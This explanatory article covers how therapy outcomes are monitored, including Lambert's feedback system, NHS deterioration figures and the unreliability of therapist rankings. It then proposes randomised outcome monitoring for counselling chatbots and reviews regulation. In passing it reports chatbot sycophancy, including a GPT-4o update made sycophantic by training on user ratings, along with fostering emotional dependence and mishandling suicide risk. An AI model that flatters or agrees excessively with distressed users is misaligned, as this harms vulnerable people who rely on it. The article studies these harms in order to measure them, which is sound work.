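The table shows expected scores and thresholds for Femi, an invented client who starts at 80. The expected scores follow a logarithmic curve, and the thresholds are based on a standard deviation of 14 points in clients' scores around that curve, close to the figure Lambert gives.

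| Session | Expected score | Yellow from | Red from | Femi's score | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | – | – | 80 | – |
| 2 | 76 | 91 | 94 | 79 | Green |
| 3 | 73 | 88 | 91 | 89 | Yellow |
| 4 | 72 | 87 | 90 | 95 | Red |
| 7 | 68 | 83 | 86 | 77 | Green |
| 10 | 66 | 81 | 84 | 66 | Green |

At session 4, Femi is 15 points worse than when she started. If she left now, she would count as reliably deteriorated. She fills in a second questionnaire, which Lambert's system reserves for clients who are not improving as expected. Its 40 questions cover the alliance, motivation, social support and recent life events. Femi's answers show that she likes her therapist but sees no point in the exercises. She and her therapist agree to work on the arguments at home, which she considers the real problem. By session 10 she has improved by 14 points, enough to count as reliable improvement, but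 her score of 66 is still in the clinical range, so she has not recovered.

Lambert describes a case in which a therapist changed his mind because of a client's answers to the second questionnaire. The client, a student who was about to marry, kept asking his opinion of wedding dresses, which he took as avoidance of her fears about marriage. After an alert, her answers showed she lacked support. Her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and whenever she asked her mother about the wedding, her mother tried to make her doubt her choice. The therapist suggested a joint session with the parents.

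Most clients who trigger an alert do not deteriorate. Between 20% and 40% of clients go off course, depending on the setting, and in trials by Lambert's group only 20.1% of these clients deteriorated when their therapists received no feedback. But only 22.3% had a good outcome, so most of those who did not deteriorate also needed more help. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the client's and therapist's time, whereas a missed case can mean months of unhelpful therapy.

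### What feedback adds

In the same trials, when therapists received both the alerts and the second questionnaire with its suggestions, 5.5% of off-course clients deteriorated and 55.5% had a good outcome. These are large results for forms that take ten minutes to fill in, but nearly all of the trials took place at one university counselling centre, two of the six did not randomise clients, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system.

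*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies covering 21,699 patients and found much smaller benefits. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on average, or about one point on the PHQ-9. Assuming a therapist effect of 5%, that is roughly two-thirds of what a patient would gain by moving to a counsellor one standard deviation better. Dropout was 20.9% with feedback and 24.5% without.

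For clients who were off course, the average effect was hardly larger, at 0.17, but it depended on what the therapist received:

| Feedback about off-course clients | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.04 |
| Scores compared with an expected course | 0.12 |
| The same, plus questions and suggestions about what is going wrong | 0.36 |

The last figure comes from only six studies, but the pattern makes sense, because an alert shows a therapist that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

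The evidence that feedback prevents deterioration is weaker. In the 26 studies with data, 4.6% of clients deteriorated with feedback and 5.4% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, feedback would prevent about 8,000 clients in every million from deteriorating. Lambert's figures imply that it would prevent about 44,000, if 30% of clients go off course and feedback cuts their deterioration rate from 20.1% to 5.5%.

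Later work has not settled the size of the effect. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* lists eleven meta-analyses, whose estimates for off-course clients range from 0.17 to 0.53. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* pooled six trials with 131 therapists and found that feedback made the therapists' results more alike, so feedback may most help clients of less effective therapists.

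### Why the effects are modest

Lambert and Shimokawa, in *Collecting Client Feedback*, argue that feedback changes what therapists do only when it shows that what is happening differs from what they believed. Most clients are progressing well, and feedback confirming this gives their therapists no reason to change anything. If 30% of clients were off course, and feedback had an effect of 0.36 for them and none for the rest, the average effect would be 0.11.

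This cannot be the whole explanation, because de Jong and colleagues found nearly the same effect for all clients as for those off course. They think different systems may work in different ways. The OQ system had an effect of 0.13 for all clients and 0.25 for those off course. PCOMS, its main rival, had an effect of 0.24 for all clients and 0.08 for those off course. In PCOMS, client and therapist complete and discuss very short scales together in every session, which may improve their cooperation even when nothing has gone wrong. Clients may also give more favourable answers when the therapist is in the room.

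Many therapists ignore the feedback. In an earlier Dutch trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and only their clients benefited. Outcome measurement has become compulsory in many places, so therapists in the comparison groups of newer studies often have some of their clients' scores too. Those trials compare better monitoring with limited monitoring rather than with none.

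The true effect could be even smaller. The average effect was 0.19 in studies that measured outcomes with the same questionnaire they used for feedback, but 0.08 in studies that used a separate one. Clients who discuss their scores with a therapist every week may learn to answer the feedback questionnaire differently without feeling much better.

### How many clients get worse

Among more than 6,000 patients in routine care, about 8% showed reliable deterioration and 56% showed no reliable change, according to figures quoted in *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*. Deterioration seems to be more common in children. Lambert and Shimokawa cite a comparison in which 24% of children in community services and 14% in managed care deteriorated.

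The deterioration rate depends on how much worsening researchers require. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack of an overall population effect*, an article on Australia's subsidised therapy programme, describes an evaluation of 86,121 episodes of care that found deterioration in 10% to 20%. But the evaluation counted any worsening of at least 0.3 standard deviations, or about 2 points on the PHQ-9, whereas the NHS requires 6, so many of those clients may just have had an ordinary bad week.

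Therapy does not cause all of this deterioration. Lambert and Shimokawa point out that therapy may keep a client alive without improving their scores.

### A service that measures nearly everyone

England's NHS Talking Therapies has outcome data on nearly everyone who has a course of treatment. Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, report that this allows the results of its services to appear on public websites. (IAPT, for Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, is the programme's former name.)

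Those results leave out most of the people referred. NHS England reports that the programme received 1.81 million referrals in 2025–26, of which 1.17 million led to some contact with the service. Only 674,683 ended in a completed course, and about half of the patients in that group who started as clinical cases recovered. A course counts as completed after only two attended treatment sessions. Of the 160,175 referrals that ended in June 2026, 58,029 (36%) met that threshold.

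The latest deterioration figure is from 2023–24. Bagri (2024), in *Does the NHS Talking Therapies service have an attrition problem?*, reports that 6% of those who finished a course that year deteriorated and 26% showed no change. If the rate has stayed at 6%, about 40,000 people a year finish a course reliably worse than they started. Bagri also calculates that only 17% of referrals led to a completed course and reliable recovery. Some people were unsuitable or declined treatment, and 23% of referrals ended with treatment incomplete.

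The people missing from the results differ systematically from those included. In *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, Burke, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 121,548 records from Norfolk and Waveney in eastern England. Younger people and those from deprived areas were less likely to complete treatment and also less likely to recover, so the published recovery rate probably overstates how well the service works.

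### Why therapists are hard to rank

A service that holds all these scores could also use them to judge its therapists, but that is a much harder statistical problem than monitoring clients, because it requires separating each therapist's contribution from everything else that affects a caseload. An alert concerns only one client, and the therapist can check it by asking that client how things are going.

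Suppose a therapist sees 50 clients a year and the therapist effect is 5%. The standard error of the therapist's measured average is then 0.97 ÷ √50 = 0.14, well over half the real standard deviation between therapists (0.22). By luck alone, an exactly average therapist could appear to rank anywhere from about 11th best to 11th worst in a group of 100.

The reliability of the ranking, where 1 is perfect, is:

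number of clients × ICC ÷ (1 + (number of clients − 1) × ICC)

With 50 clients, about a year's work, the reliability of a therapist's results is 0.72. If a service used one year's results to list the worst tenth of its therapists, nearly four in ten of those listed would not belong there. Raising the reliability to 0.9 takes about 170 clients, which is more than three years' work for a therapist, but a popular chatbot could see that many people in minutes.

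This assumes full adjustment for case mix, which earlier research on therapists' effectiveness lacked, according to *Predicting Therapist Effectiveness From Their Own Practice-Based Evidence*. The choice of measure also matters. In the Australian data, clients with milder problems deteriorated most often, perhaps because they had more room to get worse. A therapist with many mild cases could therefore score well on recovery but poorly on deterioration.

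Once a league table affects pay or promotion, therapists have a reason to avoid hard cases. Suppose a therapist's 50 clients have an average 50% chance of recovery, but ten of them have only a 20% chance. Turning those ten away would raise the therapist's expected recovery rate to 57.5%, close to the 59% expected of a therapist one standard deviation above average. No client would be better off, and the ten would have to find another therapist.

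Therapists could also game the measure. NHS results cover only people who attend at least two sessions, so a therapist could benefit if an unpromising client left after the first. A therapist could also end treatment the first week a client's scores fall below the thresholds, or sit beside the client while they fill in the form.

Such incentives could also make the scores less useful for their original purpose. Lambert writes that health systems usually impose monitoring on clinicians, who often cooperate only because they have to. Clinicians tend to dismiss feedback they don't find credible, as Lambert and Shimokawa note, and they are unlikely to trust scores that their colleagues have reason to distort. A service that wants therapists to act on alerts should therefore be cautious about using the same scores to set their pay.

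## Outcome monitoring for a model that counsels millions

Popular chatbots have more than enough users for researchers to measure their results precisely, yet researchers still don't know how often chatbots make people worse, or how badly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. The 32 theoretical articles among them describe 22 kinds of possible harm, including false information, excessive agreement, emotional dependence and the sudden loss of a chatbot someone relied on.

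Another 29 articles looked at evidence on chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen tested chatbots on set messages, and only two examined conversations with patients. None established whether a bad reply had made anyone's mental health worse. Diel and colleagues excluded research on benefits, so their long list of harms doesn't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Panellists quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought chatbots were probably harming people, but nobody could measure how much.

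### Why checking transcripts is not enough

Researchers usually check a chatbot's safety by rating what it writes. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of how the chatbot handled suicide risk. They rarely faulted a chatbot for missing the risk. The next step was to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and in 53% of their ratings of that step, the clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed in a way that could do serious harm. A developer can act on such a finding at once because it shows which behaviour to change.

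A chatbot could pass every check of this kind and still have users who are getting worse. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that people can deteriorate even when no reply is overtly unsafe. A man might talk to a chatbot until three every morning. Its replies are kind and sensible, but he is sleeping four hours a night, has stopped seeing his friends and is increasingly sure that nobody else understands him. A clinician who rated the replies one by one might find nothing wrong.

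Rating whole conversations would help, as Morrin and colleagues recommend, but they note that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, and then to find out how they slept and behaved. They argue from clinical experience and reported cases, so they don't show how common such deterioration is.

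Transcripts can also make a chatbot look more harmful than it is. Diel and colleagues note that a user may recognise a bad reply and ignore it. In either case, finding out whether a reply did harm requires asking the user.

### Why the model needs a comparator

Suppose a developer does ask, and finds that 5% of a version's users have reliably deteriorated after eight weeks. That could be a good result or a bad one, because:

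measured change = change that would have happened anyway + effect of the model

The developer knows only the total change in users' symptoms, which includes change the model didn't cause. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial became less depressed without the chatbot, while students who did not get Kai became more anxious. If 5% of a version's users deteriorate, the version might therefore be harming them or protecting them, depending on how many would have deteriorated without it. More data on the same version would make the 5% more precise but wouldn't show which is true. Any trial with only one therapist has the same problem.

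Comparing people who use the model a lot with people who use it little could easily mislead. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. They also describe a randomised trial with 981 participants that MIT researchers ran with OpenAI. The kind of chatbot use the researchers assigned made no significant difference, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Without random assignment, readers could have attributed all of those worse outcomes to the chatbot.

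The best comparator depends on the decision that someone has to make.

| Comparator | What the difference shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Whether an update improved results | Both versions may be poor |
| Another company's model | Which model is the better counsellor | Both may have the same weaknesses |
| Human therapists | Whether users would do better in ordinary care | Therapists are expensive, and some users would refuse to see one |
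| No chatbot | Whether the model helps at all | People can open a different chatbot |

The previous version is the easiest comparator, since the developer already has it and can randomly assign users to either version. But a developer who compares each version only with the one before could miss a slow decline. If each of ten updates raised the deterioration rate by 0.3 percentage points, most trials would miss each increase, but the rate would go from 5% to 8%. A developer can guard against this by also comparing new versions with one fixed older version, and occasionally with human care.

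### Whom to follow and what to ask

The developer should choose the people to follow before assigning them to versions. It might invite adults who had talked to the model about their troubles on at least three days in the past month. If it chose people by what they did after assignment, the version could affect who was included. For example, a version that drove unhappy users away in the first week would have better results than one that kept them.

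For the same reason, the developer has to track users who stop using the model. Some leave because they feel better and others because it didn't help. Suppose that after eight weeks 60% of users are still active, and that 4% of active users and 8% of those who left have deteriorated. The true rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 8% = 5.6%, but a survey inside the app would find 4%.

Users could fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Both questionnaires miss much of what worries Morrin and colleagues, so the survey should also cover work, time spent with other people, and whether late-night conversations are reducing the user's sleep. The scores should stay out of the chat, because discussing them with the model could change how users answer. The developer should also not train the model on them, since training on user ratings appears to have helped make a GPT-4o update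 sycophantic.

If 5% of 31,000 people gave a worrying answer to the PHQ-9 item on thoughts of death or self-harm, someone would need to respond to 1,550 of them. A monitoring programme therefore needs clinicians as well as statisticians.

### How many people each comparison needs

To compare two deterioration rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed for each version is approximately:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

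The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two groups. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) ÷ 0.000025, or about 31,000 people in each group.

| Deterioration rates | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
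| 5% and 6% | 8,200 |
| 5.0% and 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 5.0% and 5.1% | 750,000 |

A therapist who sees 100 clients a year would need 310 years to see 31,000. If 2.7 million people rely on one version of the model, two groups of 31,000 are just over 2% of them. If the share who get worse rose by half a percentage point, that would be 13,500 more people.

The same sample can be too small for particular groups of users. If 1% of users have a history of psychosis, a random sample of 31,000 includes about 310 of them, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of their deterioration rate from 5% to 10%. The developer should therefore invite extra people from small groups that are likely to be at risk, and report their results separately. It should also examine results by severity, age, language and the problem people use the model for.

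If the developer checks 20 groups, on average one will appear to differ by chance even when the versions are identical. A stricter test reduces these false alarms but needs about 820 people per version, instead of 430, to detect a doubling. There will also be vulnerable groups nobody thought to list. Analysts can search for these groups in half of the data and use the other half to check what they find.

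### Releasing a new version to a random group first

A developer that gives a new version to everyone on the same day has no users left on the old version for comparison. It should start with a few thousand randomly chosen users and look for obvious failures. If there are none, it can give the new version to about 45,000 of the people who agreed to take part and follow an equal number who keep the old one. At a 70% response rate, about 31,000 people in each group will answer. If the new version raises the deterioration rate from 5.0% to 5.5%, about 225 more people in the trial will get worse, compared with 13,500 if the whole population had received it.

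Each person should stay on one version throughout the trial, because if a user gets a different version every day, their outcome can't be attributed to any one of them. This is difficult for companies that change their models every few weeks. They can't run an eight-week trial for every small correction to the system instructions, and they shouldn't delay an urgent safety fix. But after most updates, they could keep a random group of users on the old version for a while, unless that version is dangerous, to keep collecting evidence after the release.

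The company should decide in advance which results would stop a release. It should release a new version only if the whole 95% interval for the change in deterioration rate lies below an increase of, say, half a percentage point. If both versions have a deterioration rate of 5%, a trial needs about 30,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard. Requiring only "no significant difference" is a poor rule, since a version will nearly always pass in a small trial. With 1,000 people per version and the same 5% rate, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so a version could be much worse without failing.

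Checking the results every week also causes false alarms. With ten checks at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% even if the versions are identical. The developer can use a stricter level for each check, but may reasonably tolerate some false alarms about harm, because pausing a trial usually just leaves people with the version they already had.

Withdrawing a version that people have used for months can distress them. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, after it shut down. The users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot. A developer must still withdraw a harmful version, but should warn users if there is time, keep their notes and offer human help to those who struggle with the change.

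### Events too rare for a trial to catch

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate matters. If an event happens to each user with probability p, the probability of seeing none among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. If researchers see no cases among 300,000 users, they can exclude a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Among ten million users, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 100 cases.

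This assumes that the researchers would have learned of every case. If they would have learned of only half, the same result rules out only rates above 2 in 100,000.

The rule is also useful only for events that do not happen without the model, such as a chatbot giving a user instructions for suicide. It does not work for suicide itself, because about 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so we would expect around 42 deaths among 300,000 people even if the model had no effect. To detect a 20% rise in that rate, researchers would need to follow about three million people per version for a year. They would also have to check death records, because a follow-up survey would miss some of the deaths.

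For serious but less rare events, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, that patients be able to donate their transcripts, and that researchers link these to hospital admissions, self-harm and changes in medication. Case reports would show what to look for. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people used the chatbot without such an event.

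### When too few people answer

Even with a large number of users, a survey can be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose two versions of the model each have a million users, and version B is worse. If people whose mental health has deteriorated are less willing to answer a survey about it, the results could hide the difference between the versions.

| | Version A | Version B |
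|---|---|---|
| Users who deteriorate | 50,000 (5.0%) | 55,000 (5.5%) |
| Share of those users who answer | 20% | 16% |
| Share of other users who answer | 20% | 20% |
| Overall response rate | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Deterioration rate among those who answer | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Version B now looks better. Nearly 400,000 people answered, so the margin of error on the difference is about 0.13 points, and the result is highly statistically significant even though it is wrong. The overall response rates are almost the same, so nobody would notice the problem from them. A larger survey with the same bias would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

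NHS Talking Therapies avoids most of this problem because it has outcome data on 98.5% of the people it treats. If 5% of those people have deteriorated, the rate for everyone treated must lie between 4.9% and 6.4%, whatever happened to the rest. If only 20% had responded, the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

Chatbot users have no appointments at which to fill in a form, so many will not complete one without encouragement. A developer would do better to spend its money on reminders and payments for 45,000 people than to show a pop-up survey to millions. It could also telephone 1,000 randomly chosen people who still did not respond, to find out whether they were doing much worse than those who did.

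### Objections to monitoring users

Mental health conversations are very private, and Diel and colleagues found that theoretical articles raised data security more often than any other concern. But analysts can compare versions without reading conversations. They need only a code for each person, the version they used, their scores and a few facts such as age. They do need transcripts to learn why a version failed, but can ask a smaller group of volunteers for those. Morrin and colleagues suggest storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research environments. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, which is another reason to follow 90,000 people rather than everybody.

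A developer already tries something new on its users whenever it releases an update, but it learns little about the effects if everyone gets the update at once. Randomly assigning users to two versions that both seem safe adds little risk and produces much better evidence, though some people will object to being part of an experiment. Tracking users' mental health is an extra intrusion, so the developer should ask their permission first and let them leave at any time without losing the service.

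The case for an experiment is weaker when a developer suspects that one version is worse. Morrin and colleagues want supervised experiments on how readily a chatbot agrees with users and how it ends a worrying conversation. Testing endings would be valuable, because many chatbots refuse to continue when someone mentions suicide, and an abrupt ending may do harm. Giving distressed people a deliberately flattering chatbot is much harder to justify. Asking for consent limits the results to volunteers, and someone who is becoming paranoid about technology companies is unlikely to volunteer.

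Many users have never sought treatment and would be puzzled to receive a depression questionnaire. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Most of them presumably do not think of it as their therapist. One article that Diel and colleagues reviewed warns that chatbots may encourage people to see themselves as patients, and repeated questionnaires could do the same. It therefore makes sense to invite only people who repeatedly use the model for support. Their outcomes are still worth measuring, because a person can get worse without having asked for therapy.

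The most serious difficulty is that developers would be evaluating their own models. A company might choose a favourable questionnaire, stop following people when it suits it or publish only the good results. Outside researchers should control the random assignment, publish the analysis plan before the trial starts and see the full results. They also need a public record of when each version was in use. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* similarly calls for independent long-term research and open monitoring after release.

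If a developer refuses to cooperate, researchers can recruit people from the general public. One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, so a panel of 100,000 would include about 10,000 of them. Their choice of chatbot would not be random, and they would be spread over many versions, so researchers could detect large problems but not a difference of half a percentage point.

### What developers publish

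OpenAI's best-known estimate is that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. Diel and colleagues explain that this estimate comes from the company's own software for classifying conversations. It counts distressed users but doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. The number could even rise because the model became better at getting people to talk about their problems.

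Developers also publish tests of their models' replies. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn test of suicide and self-harm conversations that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable. In December 2025 Anthropic reported overall rates of appropriate responses in conversations that seem to have been about 15 turns long. These tests help developers compare versions before release, but they do not measure outcomes. The trial that MIT researchers ran with OpenAI measured outcomes by asking participants about loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, which shows that a developer can take part in such research.

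Outside audits mostly examine replies too. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports on SIM-VAIL, in which researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users. Each of the 30 user profiles combined a vulnerability, such as depression or psychosis, with an aim, such as getting a belief confirmed. This covers many more kinds of user than a small trial could, but it can't show whether real users recover or deteriorate.

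### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a condition. When its advisers met in November 2025, it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, but none for mental health, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA asked the advisers to consider a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who has refused therapy. It also asked them which clinical outcomes a trial should measure and how to monitor the chatbot once it was on the market.

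Medical device makers must already report certain adverse events. These reports can reveal a serious failure quickly, but only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the device. Gradual harm, such as when a user slowly stops seeing his friends, is unlikely to be reported.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists three ways companies could monitor these devices after release: repeat the tests they ran before release, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance. All three could catch an update that made replies worse, but as described, none requires checking whether patients' symptoms improved.

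The FDA is considering whether to accept less certainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical devices approved, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a trial before release tests one frozen version, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Both points are sound, but the exchange would be bad for therapy chatbots if the trial measured symptoms and the monitoring only checked replies, because a chatbot that was always polite and safe could pass indefinitely without helping anyone.

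The FDA has not decided to do any of this. Its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither guidance nor a policy change. Lenz, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and has found the FDA reluctant in practice to accept monitoring in place of earlier evidence. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

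The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It also wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device. Covington notes that the FDA has not settled which software functions meet that definition. If general assistants stay outside it, the rules will not cover the chatbots that most people use for support.

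Kayla Cristales, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, thinks that even for approved devices, the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". That would be less of a concern if outside researchers could check the data.

Several US states have restricted the use of AI in mental health care. California has gone further with SB 243, which, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals does not measure outcomes. It could rise because more users are in danger, the chatbot has become better at noticing them, or more people are using it. To tell these apart, the state would also need to know how many people used the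 chatbot and what happened to those it referred.
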